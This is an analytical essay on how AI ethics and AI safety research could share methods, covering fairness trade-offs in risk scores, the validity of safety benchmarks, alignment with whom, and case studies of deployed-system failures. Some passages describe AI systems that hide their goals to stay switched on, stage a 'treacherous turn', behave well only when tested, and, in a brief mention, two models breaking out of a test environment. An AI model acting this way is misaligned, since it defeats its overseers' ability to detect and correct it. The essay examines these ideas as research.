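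The access problem limits tests of stated reasons much less. Arcuschin and colleagues' method needs only a model's answers and written reasoning, so an outsider can use it on any model that accepts thousands of test applications and shows its reasoning. The method is harder to use on a hiring product that a vendor sells only to employers. Regulators could reduce that difficulty by requiring vendors to accept test cases from auditors, without making vendors reveal the model's internals.

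### Fair models and unjust policies

A corrected model can still serve an unjust policy. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, illustrates this with COMPAS, a tool courts use to assess defendants. Critics focused on its false alarms, which were nearly twice as common for Black defendants as for White ones. Narayanan asks whether using COMPAS would be just without that disparity. Courts would still be jailing people for crimes they might commit, which many people consider wrong whatever the defendant's race.

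With hiring tools, the problem is that they may not work. Many vendors advertise that they have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has allowed an independent audit of whether its tool predicts job performance. One video-interview tool gave a candidate a much higher score when journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Narayanan calls making such tools fair "a bandage for a bandage" if employers use them to avoid fixing a broken hiring process.

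Removing the race direction from a useless hiring model would give everyone an equally arbitrary decision, so the correction alone can't justify using the model. The tests are still useful. The journalists exposed the bookshelf problem by changing one feature at a time, and Arcuschin and colleagues' method could test for many such shortcuts at once. But showing that a tool predicts job performance would still require records of how people did after they were hired.

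Narayanan also worries that small fixes might delay deeper reform, but acknowledges that this is hard to test. Without evidence that they do, the worry is a weak reason to leave a biased model uncorrected while people are using it.

### Decisions and institutions

Narayanan argues that fairness belongs to the whole system that makes a decision, including the organization, its staff and its rules for appeals, and that calling an algorithm fair on the basis of its statistics alone is a category error. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, White defendants benefited more than Black defendants. This happened because judges in mostly White rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more in response to the scores than judges in racially mixed cities did, not because the scores were more biased than the judges. Examining the algorithm alone could not have revealed the cause.

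This limits the gains less where people defer more to the model. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with help from a simulated AI that had racial preferences. They followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. Correcting the model would change most of the biased decisions in a workplace like that, but in Kentucky it would have left the differences between judges in place.

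When an AI agent makes decisions without a person, more of the outcome depends on the model, so tests of the model's behaviour become more informative. Those tests still don't determine what goal the agent should have or how someone can appeal its decisions. Narayanan points to the Netherlands, where a system wrongly accused people of welfare fraud and the resulting scandal led the government to resign in 2021. An accurate explanation of how the system reached its decisions would have helped those people only if someone had the authority to reverse the decisions.

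Some questions about institutions also have empirical answers. Narayanan describes a survey in which Stevenson and Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. The answers implied that even a short detention does so much harm that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it. No existing tool can identify defendants who pose such a risk, and removing racial bias from COMPAS would not change that.

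## What AI safety would gain from AI ethics

Developers and customers use safety tests to compare AI models. A test score is a proxy for safety, so it can mislead in the same way as the healthcare algorithm's cost label. AI ethics researchers have ways to check such proxies, and they also study whose goals a system should serve, what happens when reasonable criteria conflict, and how systems fail once people use them.

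### What safety tests measure

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 language model benchmarks (standard tests) from six leading conferences. The reviewers assessed construct validity, which is how well a test's scores capture the intended concept. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were of contested concepts, such as "harmlessness". Only 53% gave any evidence that the test was valid, and 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models. In most of the papers that didn't, readers can't tell whether a small lead is due to chance.

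Only 8% of these benchmarks dealt with alignment, so the figures describe language-model testing in general. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found similar weaknesses. About 79% relied on pass-or-fail rates, 68% tested a single exchange instead of a conversation, and only 36 benchmarks distinguished more severe harms from less severe ones.

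A pass rate also leaves out how often real users make each kind of request. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of those about hate, but hate came up almost three times as often in real conversations. Multiplying each failure rate by how common the topic is gives about 1 unsafe answer per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hate. The estimated exposure differs by a factor of six, even though the refusal rates are less than three percentage points apart.

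*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluating generative AI is like measuring democracy or ideology, which social scientists have done for more than fifty years. Researchers first define a broad concept explicitly, in terms of things they can observe. They then build an instrument, such as a set of prompts and scoring rules, apply it and check whether the results are valid. Machine-learning researchers often skip the definition, which makes it hard to know what they have measured.

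Suppose a company wants to know how often a chatbot demeans social groups. Its definition of "demeaning" could list specific patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. An answer with two animal comparisons and one disease comparison would score 3. People from those groups can criticize the definition without understanding the software. For instance, they might object that it leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational".

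In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of check to HELM Safety, a set of tests on which Stanford researchers have scored 81 models. They asked whether the scores reflect a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. Four of its datasets might measure that tendency, but three were so easy, with average pass rates of 92% to 94%, that their scores couldn't distinguish between the models. The fourth, HarmBench, had 398 usable prompts. About half were direct requests, a quarter placed the request in a longer scenario, and a quarter asked for copyrighted text.

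The researchers fitted statistical models to 80% of the results and used them to predict the rest. A model with a separate ability for each type of prompt predicted better than the best model with only one ability (an error of 0.258 compared with 0.322). Copyright prompts differed most from the other types, probably because reproducing a protected text depends mainly on what an AI model has memorized.

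Invented results for two models show why this matters.

| Type of prompt | Number | Model A passes | Model B passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 199 | 90% | 60% |
| Request in a longer scenario | 99 | 90% | 60% |
| Copyrighted text | 100 | 10% | 100% |
| All prompts | 398 | 70% | 70% |

A customer worried about weapons should prefer Model A, but the overall scores are equal. Separate scores for each type would solve this. Stewart and colleagues did not repeat the analysis with HarmBench's original scoring method, so the finding may depend on HELM's method, in which two language models judge the answers.

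Other evidence supports a more unified concept. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) reports that 37 alignment behaviours form one general factor, meaning that models that do well on one tend to do well on the others. Both findings can be true, since a generally well-behaved model can still have particular weaknesses. But the general factor could reflect capability rather than alignment. The same paper cites evidence that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with capability.

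Methods from the social sciences also need adapting to AI. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a test of a model's general tendencies is valid only if the results hold across different situations and scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools). It also notes that models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. If a model behaves well only during tests, a better definition of harm won't reveal the problem.

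### Whose goals a system serves

Even a valid test of whether a system does what its operator wants does not cover how the system affects other people. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, where a system's goals are consistent with its operator's, from social alignment, where they are consistent with the broader goals of society and take account of everyone the system affects. The two diverge when there are externalities, which are effects on people who neither agreed to them nor were compensated for them.

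In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommender to maximize engagement, and it increases political polarization. If this dismays him, direct alignment has failed because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on, the system is doing what he wants, and only social alignment has failed. The software and the harm are the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. A better objective would help in the first case, but in the second Mark has no reason to adopt one without a law or public pressure.

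Suppose one version of the recommender earns $10 million and does $8 million of harm to other people, while another earns $7 million and does $1 million of harm. A system aligned only with the company would choose the first version, although the second produces a larger net benefit ($6 million rather than $2 million). Making the system more obedient to the company would not change this. If the company had to pay for the harm, it would prefer the second version.

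Netflix, for example, exposed customers' private records through a contest to improve its recommendations. US law gives video records unusually strong protection, so customers could sue, and Netflix cancelled a contest after the lawsuit. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, doubt that the company would have been as willing to compromise without that legal risk.

Korinek and Balwit point out that many definitions of alignment are unclear about whose goals count. Paul Christiano defines intent alignment only in terms of what the operator wants, and Stuart Russell refers to objectives aligned with "our own" without saying who "we" are. Specifying whose goals count would show which problems better training can solve and which need governance.

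Social alignment allows some harm to others. A company may take customers from a competitor, for example, because society generally accepts competition. Social alignment also depends on direct alignment, since a society that agreed on a goal would still need AI systems to pursue it reliably. A developer's good intentions are not enough, because a developer who built a system around a mistaken idea of what society wants would be imposing that idea on everyone else.

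### When reasonable criteria conflict

People who agree that a system should serve everyone may still disagree about what that requires. For risk scores such as COMPAS, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, consider three conditions that a fair score might meet:

1. In each group, the share of people with a given score who reoffend matches that score.
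2. People who don't reoffend have the same average score in each group.
3. People who do reoffend have the same average score in each group.

They prove that a score can meet all three only if it predicts every case perfectly or if the groups reoffend at equal rates. Even meeting the conditions approximately requires being close to one of these cases.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derives a similar result for tools that simply flag people as high-risk. In any group,

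false-alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m),

where p is the share of people who reoffend, v is the share of flags that are correct, and m is the share of reoffenders the tool misses. If p differs between two groups but v and m don't, the false-alarm rates must differ. The table shows an example with invented numbers.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
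| Reoffenders flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Other people flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Share of reoffenders missed | 20% | 20% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 5% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but people who don't reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. A court could ask for a tool that reduced A's false-alarm rate to 5% and kept 80% of flags correct. By the formula, that tool would miss 80% of A's reoffenders and 20% of B's.

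In the COMPAS data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. If v (the share of flagged defendants who reoffend) and m (the share of reoffenders the tool misses) were the same for both groups, this difference alone would make false alarms 1.6 times as common for Black defendants. The actual ratio was nearly 2, partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders. The data come from official records, so unequal policing may explain some of the difference in reoffending rates.

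These results leave open whether a single objective can represent human values. A developer could give each criterion a weight and train a system to maximize the weighted sum. The weights would then determine how much of one criterion the system sacrifices to get more of another. Choosing them is an ethical decision that more data would not settle. Training a reward on the average of many people's ratings also weights their different values, even if nobody chose the weights deliberately.

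A further problem is that majority voting can fail to produce a consistent ranking when people disagree. Suppose Ann ranks three policies A, B, C, while Ben ranks them B, C, A and Carla ranks them C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B and B to C, but also C to A. As Korinek and Balwit recount, Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, under a few modest conditions, no method can always combine individual rankings into a consistent social ranking unless one person decides everything.

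Korinek and Balwit propose aligning AI systems with the preferences that nearly everyone shares, such as saving lives, and using politics and governance to settle the rest. Shared preferences limit how much the impossibility results matter for AI safety, because nearly everyone agrees that AI should not cause a catastrophe, even if they disagree about how much to give up to reduce the risk. The results matter more for an assistant that answers everyday questions about politics or health, where users' values differ.

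### How deployed systems failed

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 agenda that helped define the field, classified accidents by where the technical design went wrong. Raji and Dobbe compared three of its problems with real cases and found that the technical fault often explained only part of the failure.

In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software had failed to identify her as she crossed the road outside a crosswalk. The human operator was supposed to intervene but was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved during drives but rarely did. According to Raji and Dobbe, US investigators blamed the crash on the company's "inadequate safety culture".

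In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the car's Autopilot system did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system at any time, which AI safety researchers call safe interruptibility, but relied on it too much and did not react. Tesla checked drivers' attention through their contact with the steering wheel, which investigators found ineffective.

IBM's Watson cancer adviser failed more quietly. A Texas hospital spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy law prevented developers from using patient records, so they used medical guidelines and journal articles as a proxy for clinical experience. When US regulators approved a new drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines. Four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The program closed before any doctor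 trusted Watson enough to use it on patients.

Raji and Dobbe picked these cases to illustrate an argument, so the cases don't show how often organizations cause AI failures. The technical faults mattered too, since a car that recognized the pedestrian could have stopped. But the cases show that an override or a monitoring system can be in place and still not protect anyone. The doctors who used the healthcare algorithm also corrected little or none of its bias. A safety researcher who designs a way to stop a machine could therefore also test whether tired or distracted people use it in time.

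### Race in AI safety research

Safety measures can also fail some groups more than others. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) examined how often safety research considers this, using a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total and overtook ethics papers in 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities.

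The two fields also used different evidence.

| Share of papers that | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Include a study of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Use evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Include an audit | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Silva and Oduro interpret the results through the work of Sylvia Wynter, who argues that modern Western thought treats the white, middle-class man as the standard for all humanity. In their view, this standard determines whose suffering counts as a catastrophe and whose counts only as bias.

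Part of the split comes from how they defined the two fields. They limited safety to work on highly capable systems and catastrophic risks, and classified most research on social bias in language models as ethics. They admit that this makes their finding that race research belongs to ethics "partly true by construction", and offer three checks that they say do not depend on the classification.

These checks vary in strength. The number of safety papers that mention race still depends on how safety is defined, because most papers on racial bias in language models were not classified as safety papers. The words used to describe racial harm are better evidence, and only 3 of 254 papers focused on race used safety terms. But the language model that judged the wording had also been given each paper's classification. The strongest check is where the papers were published. Three ethics conferences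 published 55% of the race-focused papers but only 2.5% of all papers, though an ordinary division of labour between the fields could produce the same pattern.

The sample also leaves out preprints, workshops and industry reports. Only 28 of the safety papers dealt with control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability tests or biological risks, so the conferences contain little research even on the catastrophes that many safety researchers worry about most.

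The most useful finding for safety researchers is that their own tools, including toxicity filters and alignment training, can harm racialized users, especially speakers of African American English. Silva and Oduro found papers showing this, but those papers presented it as an ethics problem. An average error rate can easily hide the harm. If a filter wrongly blocks 10% of harmless messages from a group that sends 5% of all harmless messages, and 1.6% of everyone else's, its overall error rate is only about 2%. Testing the filter separately for each dialect would reveal the difference.

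### Failures without a record

A safety researcher who cares only about extinction still needs valid tests and overseers who pay attention. Some safety researchers reply that other risks matter more. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, as saying in 2023 that after human extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter". They also quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called machines that surpass human intelligence a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. These are arguments about priorities, and they don't remove the need for valid tests and attentive overseers even if both are right.

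A stronger objection is that records of past harm are weak evidence about failures that haven't happened yet. Raji and Dobbe want researchers to validate safety problems against real cases, but no crash report describes a system that understands its overseers and deceives them to protect its goal. If such a failure could be catastrophic, waiting for a documented case would be reckless, so researchers have to study it through theory, simulations and constructed examples.

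Past cases are still relevant, though this is a good reason not to rely on them alone. A future model may fail in new ways, but the company running it could still neglect its safeguards as Uber did. Existing safety tests also mostly cover familiar problems. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the 210 benchmarks they examined tested for known risks in predetermined ways, and only two tested for entirely unforeseen ones.

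### Turning criticism into engineering

Another objection is that structural criticism can be hard to turn into engineering. Raji and Dobbe call for more attention to power and to everyone a system affects, but an engineer still wouldn't know from this what to build or how to tell when it works. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that ethics research has often been ineffective because it misunderstood how social factors and technology interact.

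Some of the criticism can be turned into specific procedures and tests. A company could conclude from the Uber crash that managers should review a fixed share of test drives and that someone should check whether they do. Wallach and colleagues offer a more general method, in which the people affected help define a harm and engineers then build a test for it. They concede that getting machine-learning researchers to adopt it will take a lot of work.

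Other problems that critics raise have no engineering solution because they are conflicts of interest. For example, Netflix's customers needed a privacy law more than a better recommendation algorithm.

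## The case for sharing analyses, premise by premise

Safety researchers could use the checks on test scores that AI ethics has developed, and ethics researchers could use tools from AI safety for examining models. Whether the fields should make a habit of this depends on an argument with four premises:

1. Some failures that the two fields study share a mechanism.
2. Each field knows something useful that the other lacks.
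3. Carrying that knowledge over costs less than rediscovering it.
4. The gain outweighs what sharing costs in focus, independence and credibility.

If all four premises hold for a particular failure, researchers in both fields should share their analyses of it. The fields wouldn't have to merge or agree about which risks matter most. But the argument depends on every premise, so modest doubts add up. Someone who is 80% confident in each premise, and treats them as independent, should be only 41% confident in all four.

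### Whether any mechanisms are shared

The three pairs support a limited version of this premise, because some changes to a proxy, the training cases or the training signal work against failures from both fields. Some safety researchers would reply that this is weak evidence about the systems that worry them most, since superhuman systems would fail in ways no present system does.

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, explains the reasoning, which comes from Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. A system's final goal is what it pursues for its own sake, and its instrumental goals are steps toward that. Almost any final goal is compatible with high intelligence, so a very capable system could pursue something worthless to people. Whatever its final goal, it would do better by staying switched on, acquiring resources, keeping its goal unchanged, and hiding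 that goal if people would object to it. Bostrom's "treacherous turn" is the moment when such a system stops behaving well because it has become strong enough to overpower people.

A system like this would defeat the kind of check that exposed the healthcare algorithm. That check worked because the algorithm scored patients the same way whether or not anyone was checking. A system that behaved well until it had an opportunity to do otherwise would leave no earlier misbehavior to find. Häggström concedes that the framework isn't a mathematical theorem, but considers it well supported after more than a decade of criticism.

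The framework explains how a bad goal becomes dangerous, but not how a system gets one. The goal could come from a faulty proxy or a misleading feature of the training data, and correcting that early might help with both present and future systems. So the objection works against remedies that rely on seeing a failure in a system's behaviour, but not necessarily against remedies that stop the goal from forming.

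Some ethics researchers have nearly the opposite doubt. They point out that worries about losing control presume abilities that deployed systems often lack, and that debates about a system's values tend to skip whether it works at all. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) also takes seriously the problem of whether general-purpose AI works, warning that people misunderstand what AI products can do and rely on them too much, that misleading advertising could make this worse, and that some faults may appear only in real use.

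This doubt now applies less to the leading models, since the two OpenAI models that broke out of their test environment in 2026 were clearly capable. It still applies to many weaker products, but the premise doesn't require impressive abilities. The racing boat threatened no one, yet its failure has the same remedy as the healthcare algorithm's failure, a better proxy. The doubt does show that some safety scenarios have no counterpart in most products people use today.

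### What each field lacks, and a lesson from fish oil

Two groups of researchers can each have half of an answer without knowing it. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson suggested fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's phenomenon, a condition in which cold or stress triggers attacks that cut off blood flow to the fingers or toes. He combined findings from two sets of articles that didn't cite each other. One linked the condition to unusually thick blood, and the other reported that fish oil made blood thinner.

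Swanson called this kind of finding "undiscovered public knowledge". *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* describes how to look for it. A researcher searches for articles about a problem C and articles about a possible remedy A, then lists the terms B that appear in the titles of both sets. If A affects B and B affects C, then A may affect C. This conclusion is only a hypothesis, because the effect might be too weak to matter, or B might be a symptom of C instead of a cause.

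*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a test of the idea, although the trial may have been planned independently of Swanson. Thirty-two patients took 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. After six weeks, the median time before cold triggered an attack had risen from 31 to 47 minutes in the fish-oil group. Fish oil helped only the patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no known cause, and not those with secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies diseases such as lupus.

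The evidence is weaker than it looks. Among patients with primary Raynaud's who had an attack in the first cold test, 5 of 11 taking fish oil later had none, compared with 1 of 9 taking olive oil. The paper reports a p-value of 0.05 for that difference, but a two-sided exact test on the same counts gives about 0.16. ConsumerLab, a company that reviews supplements, still describes studies of supplements for primary Raynaud's as small and preliminary.

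The case supports the premise that separate literatures can contain complementary knowledge. It also shows the risk of jingle, since "Raynaud's" is one name for conditions with different causes. A remedy that may work for one of them seems not to work for the other, which nobody could have learned by comparing titles.

It is also a famous success, so it can't show how often such connections prove correct. Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues, who develop software for Swanson's method, count roughly 25 specific hypotheses from the main research groups, some of which have passed experimental tests, but they don't give a success rate. They also say that the more surprising a proposed connection is, the less likely it is to be true, other things being equal. A surprising link between AI ethics and AI safety therefore needs more testing than an obvious one, though the obvious one may add little.

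Unlike the researchers in Swanson's two literatures, those in AI ethics and AI safety know about each other and argue in public. Some methods, such as erasing concepts from a model, have already moved between the two fields. One could therefore object that no easy discoveries remain.

But researchers can know that a field exists without knowing its methods. In the interviews by Bo and colleagues, a technical researcher said that the hard part is defining what counts as a bad output, and that they had assumed in their own work that someone had already done it. Ethics researchers have methods for doing this. The interviews also show that sharing can't make up for evidence that nobody has collected. A governance researcher said that the studies AI policy needs don't exist yet, and another said there is very little evidence about AI's effects on people.

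### Whether borrowing is cheaper than rediscovery

Swanson needed only a library to find the connection, but testing it took a clinical trial. Testing a connection in AI research could also be expensive if the borrowed method involves studying people. One researcher Bo and colleagues interviewed had planned an experiment on how people work with AI, at a cost of about $300,000, but couldn't run it after losing a grant. Another estimated that a computational paper costs under $1,000.

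Bo and colleagues also asked survey respondents how much certain barriers had affected their research with human participants, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (highly). Lack of time scored highest overall, at 2.6. The table compares technical researchers with sociotechnical ones, who study AI systems together with the people around them.

| Barrier | Technical | Sociotechnical |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.9 | 0.9 |
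| Preference for existing data | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| Ethics approval | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Lack of funding | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Lack of participants | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Scores for the first three barriers differed significantly between disciplines. A colleague from another field could help with those, for instance by explaining how to get ethics approval. Money and participants are scarce for both groups, so sharing knowledge would help less with those shortages.

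Researchers' attitudes are another obstacle. For serious present-day problems, sociotechnical researchers rated methods that involve people 0.74 points more useful than methods that don't. By the survey's statistical model, the difference was only 0.42 for technical researchers, and about 0.09 when the problem was serious but in the future. Some of this reluctance is reasonable, since nobody can run an experiment on human extinction. The interviewees were probably more open to research with people than most of their colleagues, so the real resistance may be greater.

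These costs look like a strong objection to borrowing, but a team that invented its own way of studying people would need participants and ethics approval too. The relevant comparison can be written down. Let L be the cost of learning a borrowed method, K the cost of testing it in the new setting, D the cost of developing a new method, and p the chance that the borrowed one works. A team that tries borrowing first, and develops its own method only if that fails, expects to pay

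L + K + (1 − p)(D + K).

A team that develops its own method straight away pays D + K, assuming that the method works. Borrowing is cheaper on average if

p > (L + K) / (D + K).

Suppose learning the method costs $50,000 and developing a new one costs $500,000. If the test is a $1,000 computational experiment, borrowing pays off when the method's chance of working, p, is more than 10%. If the test is a $300,000 study of people, p has to be above 44%. So when tests are cheap, borrowing is worthwhile even if it is uncertain whether the two failures share a mechanism. When tests are expensive, researchers should first compare the parts of the two failures, which costs little and gives a better estimate of p.

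Many of these methods take little effort to test. Stewart and colleagues checked a safety benchmark using existing scores, and anyone with access to a model can change one detail of a résumé and compare the results. Some knowledge needs hardly any adaptation. For example, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* reproduced an earlier taxonomy of the ways AI products fail to work, although learning to apply a taxonomy is much harder than reprinting it.

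Borrowing with too little effort risks what Bo and colleagues call "human-washing". A safety team could add a hasty user study to a paper to make its conclusions look better supported, without the skill to design a study that answers the question. Borrowing would then save no effort, because someone would have to redo the work. Bo and colleagues cite explainable AI as a field that suffered from ignoring research on people. Its researchers built tools on the assumption that explanations would help users make better decisions, but later experiments found that explanations can make people rely on AI too much.

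### Credibility: Christiano and Casper

Borrowing could damage a field's reputation even when it is useful and takes little effort. In 2022, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned that companies were using alignment methods to make chatbots extremely cautious and inoffensive. People frustrated by those chatbots might turn against alignment, including the work meant to prevent a catastrophe. Christiano therefore wanted to separate the technical problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers want from companies' decisions about what they want the systems to do.

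Stephen Casper accepted the warning but denied that work on existential safety is separate from present-day problems. Making self-driving cars safe requires better ways to detect unusual situations. A good recommender has to infer what people really want rather than what they seem to want. Laws against discriminatory AI would create definitions of harm, ways to seek redress, and procedures that could slow the release of riskier systems. Casper expects tools and rules like these to be useful when the stakes are higher.

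Casper also claimed that neglect of present-day problems causes far more backlash against alignment than inoffensive chatbots do, and called this "overwhelmingly clear". The evidence is thin and consists mainly of conversations with sympathetic outsiders who felt dismissed. One reader replied that the people building AI see many ethics researchers as scolds, so safety researchers would gain influence by keeping their distance from ethics researchers. Both could be right, since outsiders and AI developers may react differently.

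Their disagreement matters less for sharing analyses than for sharing a public identity. A safety researcher can use an ethics researcher's method for validating a test without endorsing any company's content rules. Borrowing is riskier when the work is politically contested. If a company advertised the removal of racial bias from a hiring model as an alignment success, people who disliked the company's idea of fairness might blame alignment, as Christiano feared. Describing exactly what the method changes and who chose to use it would reduce that risk but not eliminate it.

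### Absorption: Gebru and Torres

Ethics researchers have a different reason to be wary. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres argue that the drive to build artificial general intelligence is rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. The acronym stands for seven related movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a moral priority). Gebru and Torres say the people behind this drive use the language of "safety" to evade accountability while their systems harm marginalized groups and concentrate power. They would prefer researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which developers can create safety protocols.

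If they are right, ethics researchers who join a safety project risk lending it credibility while it drops their main questions. A joint paper on hiring might keep a fairness metric but leave out the question of whether to automate hiring decisions. Safety groups' greater resources make this more plausible. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, reports that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees said of a conference meant for both fields that "the safety groups have money and presence", and another found its attempts to bridge the fields superficial.

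Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of digging up old connections to discredit people. He complains, for example, that they quoted Geoffrey Hinton's comparison of superhuman AI with bias and discrimination but cut the end of the sentence, where Hinton added that bias and discrimination are happening now and need urgent attention. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't answer the worry about accountability. A method's intellectual origins don't affect whether it detects discrimination, but it still matters who decides how to use the results.

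The risk of dilution also depends on who adopts the other field's tools or terms. An ethics researcher who uses a safety tool to test a lender's model still chooses the question. Dilution is more likely when a well-funded safety team adopts a term such as "fairness" and decides alone what it means. One protection is to involve the affected people in defining the harm, as Wallach and colleagues propose.

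### Independence

Separate fields can also catch each other's mistakes. Suppose each field misses a fraction m of the faults in a system, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The share of faults that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m).

If each field misses 20% of faults and the misses are independent, both miss the same 4%. Sharing methods might lower each field's miss rate to 12% but raise the correlation between their misses to 0.5, because both now make the same assumptions. Both would then miss the same 6.7% of faults. At a 12% miss rate, sharing reduces the number of faults that both miss only if the correlation stays below about 0.24.

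These numbers are invented, and the problem arises only where both fields would otherwise have examined the same system, which often isn't the case. But the example suggests that it is sensible for each field to examine a system with its own methods before they compare results. Adopting one common benchmark would be riskier, because a flaw in it would mislead both fields.

Independence can also do harm. Lister's success was stronger evidence for disinfection because he worked independently of Semmelweis, but maternity hospitals adopted the remedy more than thirty years after Semmelweis introduced chlorine washing in Vienna, and many women died in the meantime.

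### Focus, and whether the conflict is a misunderstanding

Much of the hostility between the fields comes from a belief that they compete for a fixed amount of attention and money. In the 2026 version of the essay, Häggström attributes the perceived conflict mostly to misunderstandings. Attention to one field could take attention from the other, but it could also increase interest in AI's effects generally and so benefit both.

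Some evidence supports the second possibility. Häggström cites an analysis by Grunewald, which found that AI ethics gained attention and resources in 2023 after the open letters about extinction risk. That year's surge of interest in chatbots could have caused the increase by itself. An experiment by Friedrich gives better evidence of causation. People who first read about AI safety concerns showed more support for addressing AI ethics problems. Häggström considers neither study conclusive.

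Häggström, who works mostly on the safety side, found that calls for the other field to step back come overwhelmingly from AI ethics. He sees the two fields as natural allies against accelerationists, who fear that caution and regulation will delay AI's benefits. But an alliance on regulation could succeed without a shared failure mechanism, and the fields could exchange useful methods even if they disagreed about regulation.

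Misunderstanding explains only part of the conflict. Public attention may grow, but a particular grant can go to only one project, and an hour spent learning another field's methods can't be spent on anything else. Gebru and Torres also disagree with many safety researchers about who should hold power over AI and whether anyone should try to build general intelligence, and clearing up a misunderstanding about attention wouldn't settle those disagreements.

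### What each side would have to show

The table lists evidence that would support or undermine each premise for a particular failure.

| Premise | In favour of sharing | Against sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Shared mechanism | One kind of remedy prevents both failures, even as systems become more capable | The remedy works on only one failure, or stops working above some level of capability |
| Useful knowledge | A borrowed method finds faults that a team's own methods miss | The team's own methods find the same faults |
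| Lower cost | Teams that borrow find a remedy sooner, counting the time lost on failed attempts | Learning and adapting the method takes as long as inventing one |
| Net gain | Joint projects keep asking who is accountable, and the fields still catch different faults | Joint projects drop those questions, both fields start missing the same faults, or public support falls |

An experiment could test the two middle premises. Researchers could give many teams the same faulty model and give a random half of them the other field's analysis of a similar failure. They would compare how many faults each team found and how long it took. Some of the analyses should come from failures that only look similar, to measure how much time teams lose when the resemblance is false.

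The net gain is harder to measure, because sharing may help some people and harm others. A safety team might gain a better test while an ethics group loses control of how the public understands fairness. The amount of evidence needed therefore depends on what the fields plan to share. Trying a published method on an open-weight model takes few resources and is easy to abandon. Merging conferences or funding programs would be much harder to reverse, so it would require much stronger evidence that researchers could still pursue the questions each field was set up to study.
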